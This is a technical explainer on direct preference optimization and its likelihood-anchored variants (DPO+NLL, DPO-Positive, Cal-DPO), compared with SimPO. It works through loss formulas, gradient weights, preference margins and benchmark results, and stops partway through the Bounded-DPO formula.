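# How likelihood-anchored variants of direct preference optimization compare with plain DPO and SimPO

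## The losses being compared and how their results are measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A well-known side effect of DPO is that the preferred answers often become less probable during training, along with the rejected ones. Several groups have responded by adding a term to the loss, called an anchor, that keeps up the probability of the preferred answers. Researchers have tested whether anchored losses give better models than plain DPO or SimPO, a popular alternative without an anchor, but most of them were proposing a loss of their own.

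In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared when many groups were struggling to build open replications of RLHF, and that it took them some months to find data and settings that worked. Developers still use DPO, and two openly documented models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, went through a DPO stage after supervised training. Lambert thinks that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that the choice among its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

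### Preference pairs and where their text comes from

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). A person or, in most recent work, a strong language model judges which response is better. UltraFeedback, a dataset used in many of the comparisons, is typical. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's paired version as containing 64,000 prompts, each with four completions from a range of open and proprietary models. GPT-4 scored the completions, and the one with the highest mean score became the chosen response. The rejected response was picked at random from the other three.

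Text of this kind is off-policy, meaning it comes from people or from models other than the one being trained. On-policy text comes from the model being trained, which generates candidate responses for a human or AI rater to compare. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definitions.

Some preference data falls between on-policy and off-policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model and kept the best and the worst as a pair. They generated the data in a single pass before training began, and they describe this only as "closer to" on-policy. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, generated new responses before each of four rounds of training on mathematics problems. A solution with the right final answer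 could serve as a chosen response and one with a wrong answer as a rejected response. They also added the human-written solution to the pool of chosen responses so that the pool would never be empty, which meant some of the text was still off-policy.

### The DPO loss

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same quantity under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. (Pang and colleagues renew this copy at the start of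 every round.) The log-ratio of a response measures how far training has moved it:

$$r_w = \log\Big(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\Big), \qquad r_l = \log\Big(\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\Big)$$

A positive log-ratio means that the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative one that it has become less probable. For a single pair the DPO loss is

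$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive coefficient that the experimenter sets. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. The quantity inside the sigmoid, $\beta(r_w - r_l)$, is the preference margin.

The formula follows from RLHF in a few steps, which Lambert sets out in full. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution: multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the rewards of the two responses gives

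$$r(x,y_w) = \beta r_w + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad r(x,y_l) = \beta r_l + \beta\log Z(x)$$

with the model in training now standing in for the exact solution. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. That is fortunate, since nobody could compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. The DPO loss is what remains. Many papers accordingly call $\beta r_w$ the "implicit reward" of the chosen response and plot it over the course of training. A curve below zero means that the chosen responses have become less probable than they were at the start.

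The coefficient $\beta$ comes from the RLHF penalty, and larger values keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

### How the loss falls while the chosen response loses probability

The subtraction that removes $Z(x)$ also makes the DPO loss depend only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss can therefore decrease while both log-ratios fall, provided that the rejected one falls faster.

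Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model assigns probability 0.40 to the chosen response, 0.30 to the rejected response, and 0.30 to a third response that is not in the training data. In this example, $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

Suppose training moves the three probabilities to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The chosen log-ratio is now $\log(0.30/0.40) = -0.288$ and the rejected one is $\log(0.05/0.30) = -1.792$. The difference is 1.504, the preference margin is 0.150, and the loss is 0.621. The loss has fallen even though the chosen response has lost a quarter of its probability and the probability of the third response, which no judge evaluated, has more than doubled.

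Most people would hope for an outcome like 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The difference between the log-ratios is then only 0.811 and the DPO loss is 0.653, so by that measure this is the worse of the two results.

Razin and colleagues named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses across the dataset. They apply the term to a single pair in the same way. The definition doesn't address whether the displacement is harmful, which depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen ones lose.

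Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, its log-ratio goes to minus infinity, and the DPO loss approaches its minimum for practically any probability of the chosen response.

### Three anchored losses, and SimPO

**DPO+NLL** adds the ordinary loss of supervised training, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response:

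$$L_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the supervised term. Three groups arrived at this combination in 2024. Pang and colleagues wanted preference training to improve reasoning, where earlier methods of this kind had brought moderate gains at best. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from NVIDIA, describes a weighted supervised loss on the chosen responses and a filter that keeps only high-quality ones, so that the model does not learn to copy poor responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives the same loss from theory. It argues that a model can come to favour responses that the data hardly cover, where its implicit reward is unreliable, and that a supervised term counters this by giving more weight to the chosen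 responses.

Cho and colleagues omit the division by length that Pang and colleagues apply to the supervised term, so the same $\alpha$ gives that term much more weight. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, a weight of 1 with the division equals a weight of 0.005 without it.

**DPO-Positive** comes from Pal and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024 because DPO was failing to raise the probability of chosen responses. In the notation used above, the version that Cho and colleagues give is

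$$L_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero when the trained model assigns the chosen response at least as much probability as the reference model does. Otherwise, it grows with the shortfall and reduces the preference margin.

**Cal-DPO** is the proposal of Xiao and colleagues, whose complaint was that DPO and its relatives fit the relative values of the implicit rewards and ignore the absolute ones. They add two squared errors that pull each log-ratio toward a fixed target:

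$$L_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \Big(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Because true reward values are unavailable, every chosen response is given a reward of $1/2$ and every rejected one a reward of $-1/2$. The targets are these rewards divided by $\beta$, which no longer appears in the first term and only sets the targets. Xiao and colleagues typically used a $\beta$ of 0.001, which makes the targets +500 and −500.

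Targets that far from zero are often unreachable. A probability cannot exceed one, so a chosen response with a log-probability of −200 under the reference model can have a log-ratio of at most +200. When the target is out of reach, the calibration term keeps pushing the log-ratio toward it, but training cannot settle there.

**SimPO** has neither a reference model nor an anchor:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

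Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, computed by dividing each response's log-probability under the model in training by its number of tokens. DPO trains on log-ratios against a reference model, but generation uses no reference model and is guided roughly by the average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to remove this mismatch by training on that average directly. Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation. The constant $\gamma$ is the gap by which the chosen response must lead. With a larger $\gamma$, a pair that is already in the right order keeps contributing to training for longer. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, so values of $\beta$ do not carry over between SimPO and DPO.

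Several studies also use contrastive preference optimization (CPO) as a baseline. CPO resembles DPO+NLL without the reference model. It compares the plain log-probabilities of the two responses and adds a supervised term on the chosen one.

The three-response example shows clear differences between these losses. The table gives each loss before training and after the two updates described earlier, treating every response as one token long. Values can be compared only within a row. The DPO+NLL row uses the $\alpha$ of 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Pang and colleagues settled on for mathematics problems; the $\lambda$ of 10 is illustrative.

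| Loss and settings | Before training | Chosen falls to 0.30, rejected to 0.05 | Chosen rises to 0.60, rejected falls to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.621 | 0.653 |
| DPO+NLL, β = 0.1, α = 1 | 1.609 | 1.825 | 1.164 |
| DPO-Positive, β = 0.1, λ = 10 | 0.693 | 0.764 | 0.653 |
| Cal-DPO, β = 0.1 (targets +5 and −5) | 50.69 | 38.45 | 42.59 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.928 | 0.073 | 0.264 |

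The supervised term and the positive penalty both make the loss higher after the first update than before training, as an anchor is meant to, but not under all conditions. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the DPO+NLL loss is lowest after the first update, as the DPO loss is. With DPO-Positive, a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh the penalty. If that probability drops to 0.01 instead of 0.05, the loss ends below its starting value even though the chosen response's probability is still 0.30. Cho and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that the penalty does not remove the dominance of the rejected response.

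SimPO behaves like DPO here, as one would expect of a loss without an anchor. Cal-DPO is the odd one. Multiplying out its two squares gives

$$r_w^2 + r_l^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}(r_w - r_l) + \frac{1}{2\beta^2}$$

The third term falls as the gap between the log-ratios widens, however the gap arises, and the first update produces nearly twice the gap of the second. The first two terms are the anchor. For a given gap, they are smallest when the chosen log-ratio has risen as much as the rejected one has fallen, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the gap. The third term outweighs the other two in this small example. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and can have far larger log-ratios, which give the squared terms more weight, so the example is not a prediction about Cal-DPO in actual training.

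### Names that collide

Papers usually shorten DPO-Positive to DPOP, but Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method. Sun's method lowers the probability of a third response, which the reference model generates by always picking the most probable next token. The penalty applies only to pairs in which the model being trained still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. The method is not an anchor because it does not directly keep the chosen response's probability up. In a table from a 2024 or 2025 paper, "DPOP" almost certainly means DPO-Positive, but from 2026 on it could mean either method.

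The abbreviation RPO is even more ambiguous, with at least four meanings, two of which involve the loss called DPO+NLL above. Pang and colleagues use it for "reasoning preference optimization" and call their whole procedure, which repeats rounds of generation and training, Iterative RPO. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* uses RPO for DPO with a supervised term on the chosen responses.

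In the Nemotron-4 report, however, RPO stands for reward-aware preference optimization. This method trains the margin to match the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, so it learns how much better one response is and not only which is better. This RPO also includes a supervised term, but with a coefficient of only 0.00001. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later generalized the method into a framework that contains DPO and several other methods as special cases. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), also abbreviated RPO, contrasts chosen and rejected responses across different prompts as well as within one, and weights the comparisons by how similar the prompts are.

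### What the benchmarks measure

Three of the common benchmarks test open-ended chat, and a language model grades the responses. Meng and colleagues give the specifications that most later comparisons use.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions drawn from five datasets. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the tested model's answers with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The raw win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, and the length-controlled win rate statistically corrects that percentage for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

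Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical problem-solving queries. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but the opponent is an earlier version of GPT-4 (0314), and the usual score is a win rate with no correction for length.

MT-Bench is much smaller, with 80 questions in eight categories. The judge, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, rates each response from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a competing answer.

The size of these question sets limits how precisely they can measure win rates. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, not counting any variation between training runs.

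The other two benchmarks have answers that can be right or wrong. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, emphasizing the form of the answer over its content. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems that take several steps to solve. Pang and colleagues score it by whether the final number exactly matches the reference answer, so a model gets no credit for sound reasoning if the final number is wrong. The dataset also includes about 7,500 training problems, and a model trained on them has an advantage over one trained only on general chat data.

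## What each anchor does to the gradient and the preference margin

The value of a loss shows which of two outcomes training favours, but not how hard training pushes on each response. That depends on the gradient, the derivatives that the optimizer follows when it adjusts the model's parameters. DPO, SimPO and the anchored losses all depend on the model only through the log-probabilities of the two responses. For a single pair, each of them therefore moves the parameters in a direction of the form

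$$W_w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\;-\;W_l\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the log-probability of response $y$ rises fastest. $W_w$ is the weight on raising the chosen response and $W_l$ the weight on lowering the rejected one. The losses differ only in these two numbers, and an anchor works by making $W_w$ larger relative to $W_l$.

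### The weights under each loss

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and in DPO $z$ is the preference margin, $m = \beta(r_w - r_l)$. The reference model is frozen, so any change in a response's log-probability changes its log-ratio by the same amount. DPO's weights are therefore

$$W_w = W_l = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

At the start of training the margin is zero and both weights equal $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with the common $\beta$ of 0.1. They never exceed $\beta$, and they shrink as the margin grows. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that the decline is exponential, because $\sigma(-m)$ is at most $e^{-m}$ once the margin is positive.

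DPO+NLL leaves $W_l$ unchanged and adds a constant to $W_w$. The constant is $\alpha/|y_w|$ if the supervised term averages over tokens and $\alpha$ if it sums over them. It doesn't depend on the margin or the rejected response, so it makes up a growing share of the gradient as the margin grows and DPO's weight shrinks. On a pair with a very large margin, DPO+NLL is close to ordinary supervised training on the chosen response.

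DPO-Positive has the same weights as DPO as long as the chosen log-ratio is zero or higher. Below zero, the penalty changes the quantity inside the sigmoid to $m' = \beta\big((1+\lambda)r_w - r_l\big)$, and the weights become

$$W_w = \beta(1+\lambda)\,\sigma(-m'), \qquad W_l = \beta\,\sigma(-m')$$

Cho and colleagues keep the $\lambda$ of 5 from the paper that introduced the method. With this value, the chosen response gets six times the weight of the rejected one whenever the penalty is active. Both weights are 0.05 at the start of training, and if the chosen response then falls even slightly below its reference probability, its weight jumps to 0.30.

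For Cal-DPO the weights are

$$W_w = \sigma(r_l - r_w) + 2\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta} - r_w\Big), \qquad W_l = \sigma(r_l - r_w) + 2\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta} + r_l\Big)$$

In each case the first part comes from the DPO-like comparison of the two responses and the second from the calibration term. Before training, the first part is 0.5 and the second is $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1,000 when $\beta$ is 0.001. The comparison therefore supplies about 5% of the initial gradient at the larger $\beta$ and 0.05% at the smaller, so Cal-DPO is in practice almost entirely a regression toward its two targets.

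SimPO weights the chosen and rejected responses by $(\beta/|y_w|)\,s$ and $(\beta/|y_l|)\,s$, where $s = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l)\big)$, so the longer response gets the smaller weight. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, the chosen weight is two-thirds of the rejected weight, whereas an anchor raises the chosen weight relative to the rejected one.

### One pair under each loss

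In this example, the chosen response has a log-ratio of −2, the rejected response has a log-ratio of −10, and each is 200 tokens long. Training has made both responses less probable, the rejected one far more so. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and $\sigma(-0.8)$ is 0.31, so DPO's weight on each response is 0.031. For the SimPO row, we also assume that the reference model gave the two responses the same probability.

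| Loss and settings | Weight on raising the chosen response | Weight on lowering the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| DPO+NLL, β = 0.1, α = 1, averaged | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| DPO+NLL, β = 0.1, α = 1, summed | 1.031 | 0.031 |
| DPO-Positive, β = 0.1, λ = 5 | 0.330 | 0.055 |
| Cal-DPO, β = 0.1 | 14.0 | −10.0 |
| Cal-DPO, β = 0.001 | 1,004 | 980 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

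The ratio within a row matters more than the absolute size. Cho and colleagues trained with AdamW and Xiao and colleagues with RMSprop. Both optimizers divide a gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a weight of 1,000 doesn't produce steps a thousand times larger than a weight of 1.

For this pair, DPO-Positive's penalty subtracts 10 from a log-ratio gap of 8, which lowers the quantity inside the sigmoid from 0.8 to −0.2. The loss then exceeds its starting value, even though the rejected response has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its reference probability. DPO-Positive pushes harder than DPO on the chosen response and, as a side effect, on the rejected one too, raising the weight on lowering it from 0.031 to 0.055.

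Cho and colleagues argue that the penalty becomes substantial only when the probability of the chosen response approaches zero. That may be true only because their example gives the whole chosen response a reference probability of 0.4. In a 200-token response, a log-ratio of −2 means each token has lost about 1% of its probability on average, and the penalty is already large enough to reverse the sign of the margin inside the loss.

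Cal-DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1 is the only case in the table with a negative weight on lowering the rejected response. The response's log-ratio is already −10, below its target of −5, so training raises it. The other losses in the table can do this only as a side effect, since their weights on lowering the rejected response are always positive. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, Cal-DPO's target is −500, so training keeps lowering the same response's log-ratio.

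Rewriting the calibration term makes it clearer what $\beta$ does:

$$\Big(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

The first square on the right pulls the gap between the log-ratios toward $1/\beta$, and the second is the anchor. For this pair, the anchor adds an upward push of 12 to both responses at either value of $\beta$. The gap term pushes the responses apart with a weight of 2 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 992 when $\beta$ is 0.001. At the smaller $\beta$, the anchor is a minor part of the gradient, and the total weights on the two responses are almost equal in size, as in DPO.

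### Summed and averaged supervised terms

Cho and colleagues claim that with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, the supervised term outweighs DPO's contribution on the chosen response by at least a factor of ten. This is correct for the loss as they write it, because DPO's weight cannot exceed 0.1 and the supervised term's weight is always 1. The ratio is 20 at the start of training and about 32 for the worked pair.

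The claim fails for the averaged version that Pang and colleagues use, where the supervised term's constant weight for a 200-token response is only a tenth of DPO's initial weight. The two weights start equal only for a 20-token response. For the 200-token response, the supervised term's weight equals DPO's when the margin reaches 2.9 and is ten times as large at 5.3. The supervised term eventually dominates, as Cho and colleagues say, but only on pairs that DPO has already separated widely.

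It isn't clear which form produced their results. They based their code on TRL, an open-source training library, and re-implemented DPO-Positive because the library lacked it, which suggests that they used the library's own option for DPO+NLL. *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation page for DPO in TRL, states that DPO sums log-likelihoods over tokens, but its sentence introducing the supervised option doesn't specify whether that loss is a sum or an average. Supervised training code usually averages. If this option does too, the factor of ten applies to the formula in the paper but not to the runs.

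The same page can also mislead readers because version 0.9.4 describes the option as a supervised loss together with "a weighted DPO loss", which attaches the coefficient to DPO. The placement makes no difference when the coefficient is 1, but lowering it to 0.1 would make the anchor ten times stronger relative to DPO if it multiplies the DPO loss, and ten times weaker if it multiplies the supervised loss.

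Averaging also makes the anchor weaker for longer responses, so they get the least protection. With an $\alpha$ of 1, the anchor gives a chosen response of 50 tokens a constant weight of 0.02 and one of 500 tokens a weight of 0.002, while DPO's weight on the two is the same at any given margin. A summed term gives the same weight to responses of any length.

### Why an anchor can cost margin

The weights describe pushes, and a push on one response usually moves the other as well, because both are text on the same subject from the same model. Suppose that a push of weight one on the chosen response raises its log-probability by $A$ and the rejected response's by $C$. A downward push of weight one on the rejected response lowers it by some amount $B$ and lowers the chosen response by the same $C$. (The cross-effects are equal because both come from the inner product of the two gradients.) After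 a small step, up to a common factor, the changes are

$$\Delta r_w = W_w A - W_l C, \qquad \Delta r_l = W_w C - W_l B$$

In DPO the weights are equal, so the chosen response loses probability whenever $C$ is larger than $A$. A supervised term with constant weight $\alpha$ adds $\alpha A$ to the chosen log-ratio and $\alpha C$ to the rejected one, which changes the gap between them by $\alpha(A - C)$. This change is negative when $C$ is larger than $A$, so on a single pair the supervised term slows the growth of the margin in exactly the cases where DPO alone would lower the chosen response's probability.

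With $A = 1$, $C = 1.5$, $B = 4$ and the weights of the worked pair, DPO lowers the chosen log-ratio by 0.016 and widens the gap by 0.062. Adding the averaged supervised term changes little, since the chosen log-ratio still falls by 0.011 and the gap widens by 0.060. DPO-Positive raises the chosen log-ratio by 0.25 but narrows the gap by 0.03. The summed supervised term raises the chosen log-ratio by 0.98 and narrows the gap by 0.44. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off between raising the chosen log-ratio and widening the gap follows from the algebra.

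An anchor stops the chosen response's likelihood from falling only if the ratio of its weights, $W_w/W_l$, exceeds $C/A$. This ratio is 1 for DPO, and 6 for DPO-Positive whenever its penalty is active. For DPO+NLL at the start of training, it is 21 if the NLL term is summed over tokens, but only 1.1 if the term is averaged over 200 tokens.

This analysis covers one pair and one small step of plain gradient descent, but real displacement seems to involve many pairs at once. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single DPO step on one pair and found that the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the data. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely.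 They attribute this partly to semantic correlations between responses, which cause an update for one response to affect others. If so, much of the cross-effect on a chosen response would come from other pairs.

### Which losses limit the margin

Plain DPO can stop widening the preference margin at a finite value, but it seldom has such a stopping point on the datasets these studies use. Kim and colleagues show that, ignoring correlations between responses, a DPO step raises a response's probability when its observed win rate in the data exceeds the win rate the model implies, and lowers it when the observed rate is smaller. For one pair, the implied win rate is $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. If eight of ten raters prefer the first response, the pushes from the ten labels cancel when $\sigma(m)$ is 0.8, a margin of 1.39. The paired version of UltraFeedback has one comparison per prompt,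 so the chosen response's observed win rate is 100% and no finite margin is large enough to match it. Conflicts between similar pairs may still limit the margin.

What slows the growth is the shrinking weight. If the two log-probabilities moved independently, each in proportion to its weight, the margin after training time $t$ would satisfy

$$e^{m} + m - 1 = 2\beta^2 t$$

This growth is roughly logarithmic, so once the margin is large, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as much training as the one before.

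A supervised term does not limit the margin either. Its loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of one, which leaves the rejected response with a probability of zero and makes the margin infinite. The term can slow the margin's growth through the cross-effects. It can also reduce DPO's weight on the rejected response sooner, because raising the chosen response's probability widens the gap. DPO-Positive is identical to DPO once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, so its margin is also unbounded. SimPO's $\gamma$ shifts the loss but does not cap the margin. When the gap in average log-probability reaches the size $\gamma$ requires, the weight is still half of its maximum.

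Cal-DPO does limit the preference margin. Setting both of its gradient weights to zero gives a log-ratio gap of $1/\beta$ plus a correction smaller than one. Multiplying this gap by $\beta$ gives a preference margin of almost exactly 1, the difference between the assigned rewards of 1/2 and −1/2. Every pair has the same target, whether the chosen response is slightly or far better. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, the log-ratio gap would have to be about 1,000, which training often can't reach.

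Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits the push on the rejected response instead. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the trained model with a mixture of that probability and the reference probability. Once the rejected response is improbable, lowering its probability further hardly changes the mixture. With equal shares of each, the worked pair gets a weight of 0.053 on the chosen response and about 0.000002 on the rejected one. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and equal shares, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability if the loss falls at every step.

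They also argue that the mixture improves numerical stability. The derivatives of the DPO, DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive losses with respect to the rejected response's probability grow without limit as that probability approaches zero. The argument is weaker than it looks, because this growth does not make the gradient that reaches the network blow up. A language model's parameters act on probabilities through a softmax, where the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is at most one, and DPO's weight on the rejected log-probability goes to zero in the same limit.

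### Margins and the ranking of pairs

The trained model's implicit rewards rank a pair correctly when its margin is positive, whatever the margin's size. For this reason, Hugging Face's trainer logs the average margin separately from accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Four pairs with margins of 8, 6, −0.5 and −0.5 have an average margin of 3.25 and an accuracy of 50%, while four pairs with margins of 0.5 each have an average of 0.5 and an accuracy of 100%. An anchor that reduces large positive margins can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

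The average margin also doesn't measure the probability of the chosen responses. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss stays at its minimum if one multiplies the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and gives the remaining probability to any other text, because every margin stays the same.

A positive margin doesn't guarantee that the model is more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one, either, because the margin measures change from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues give an example with a $\beta$ of 1. The reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 below that of the rejected one, and training narrows the difference to 1. The margin is then 2 and DPO's weight has dropped to 0.119, yet the model still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. They call this premature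 satisfaction. To address it, they treat the reference model as neutral on pairs it ranks incorrectly, which keeps the weight high until the model being trained ranks them correctly. A supervised term also continues to raise the chosen response on such a pair after DPO's weight has dropped, but it does so on every other pair too.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues examined UltraFeedback with three reference models based on Llama-3-8B, and even the one already trained with SimPO gave the rejected response a higher likelihood in about 45% of pairs. They also cite a finding that after DPO training, ranking by implicit reward and ranking by likelihood agree only about half the time. Both figures need some care, since the 45% is based on whole-response log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer text, while SimPO trains on per-token averages.

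### Reported margins

Xiao and colleagues based the original claim for Cal-DPO on training curves. They compared it with DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, and on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On both datasets, the implicit reward of the rejected responses fell and the margin kept growing under either loss. The chosen reward dropped below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. They also support the claim with curves for a dialogue dataset and for film reviews. They state no final margins, so the claim is about the direction of the curves, not whether Cal-DPO's margin ends up larger or smaller than DPO's.

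A margin that is still growing at the end of training is consistent with a target too far away to reach. The rising chosen reward is harder to explain at a $\beta$ of 0.001, because the weights on the two responses stay nearly equal until the log-ratios reach the hundreds. Xiao and colleagues searched five values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1, but didn't specify in the captions which one produced the curves. A value near 0.1 would make the anchor strong enough to explain the rising chosen reward, but the margin should then level off.

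Cho and colleagues plotted log-probabilities for DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive over 100 passes through a small sample of UltraFeedback. DPO+NLL drove the probability of the chosen responses toward one and that of the rejected responses toward zero, as expected from an anchor that doesn't limit the margin. DPO-Positive moved both much less.

Margins from different papers are comparable only if they use the same $\beta$ and the same definition. A log-ratio gap of 8 is a margin of 0.8 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.008 when $\beta$ is 0.001. Xiao and colleagues define Cal-DPO's implicit reward without $\beta$, so the same gap is a margin of 8. For DPO-Positive, the worked pair would have a margin of 0.8 under Hugging Face's definition, while the penalized quantity inside the loss is −0.2.

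## Tests that run several anchors against plain DPO

Likelihood curves and preference margins don't show whether an anchored model gives better answers. To find out which anchor helps most, researchers need to train a model with each one, using the same data and starting model, and few studies have done so. Cho and colleagues found small gains over DPO on instruction following. Two studies from 2026 found that anchored models usually lose to DPO, sometimes badly, when a language model judges their chat answers. All three studies trained on UltraFeedback and proposed a method of their own.

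### Instruction following

Cho and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the models supervised training on the chosen responses, then applied each preference loss. IFEval has 541 prompts, some with several instructions, so results can be reported as the percentage of instructions a model follows or the percentage of prompts in which it follows all of them. Each percentage has a strict version and a loose version that allows superficial formatting differences. The total score is the mean of the four percentages.

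| Loss | Total, 0.5B | Prompts passed (strict), 0.5B | Total, 7B | Prompts passed (strict), 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 101 | 72.73 | 362 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 109 | 72.46 | 364 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 107 | 73.53 | 369 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 115 | 74.28 | 376 |

Adding the supervised term raises DPO's total by 0.7 to 0.8 points at both sizes. DPO-Positive scores 1.2 points above DPO at the smaller size and 0.3 below it at the larger. Under strict scoring, the best anchored method at 0.5B passes eight more of the 541 prompts than DPO does.

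These differences are too small to rank the losses. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, the standard error of a prompt-level accuracy is about 1.7 points at 0.5B and 2.0 at 7B. For the difference between two models, it is about 2.4 and 2.8 points if their errors are independent. Models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the standard error of a difference is probably smaller. But even if it were half as large, no difference in total score between two losses in the table would reach two standard errors. Cho and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so we can't estimate how much the scores vary between runs.

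At 0.5B they tested four more losses, and DPO came last of the eight. This is weak evidence against DPO because all seven comparisons rely on the same DPO run, and one unlucky run would produce the same pattern. Apart from Bounded-DPO, the losses scored between 25.25 and 26.57 on IFEval, while the supervised model they started from scored 23.03. SPPO, which scored 26.57, is a self-play method that pushes the implicit rewards toward 1/2 and −1/2. Cal-DPO's calibration term has the same targets, so SPPO's score is the nearest thing to an IFEval result for Cal-DPO.

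Bounded-DPO, their own proposal, came first at both sizes. Let $\mu$ be the share of the trained model in the mixture that replaces the rejected response's probability. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(r_w - \log(\mu e^{r_l} + 1 - \mu)\big)\Big)$$

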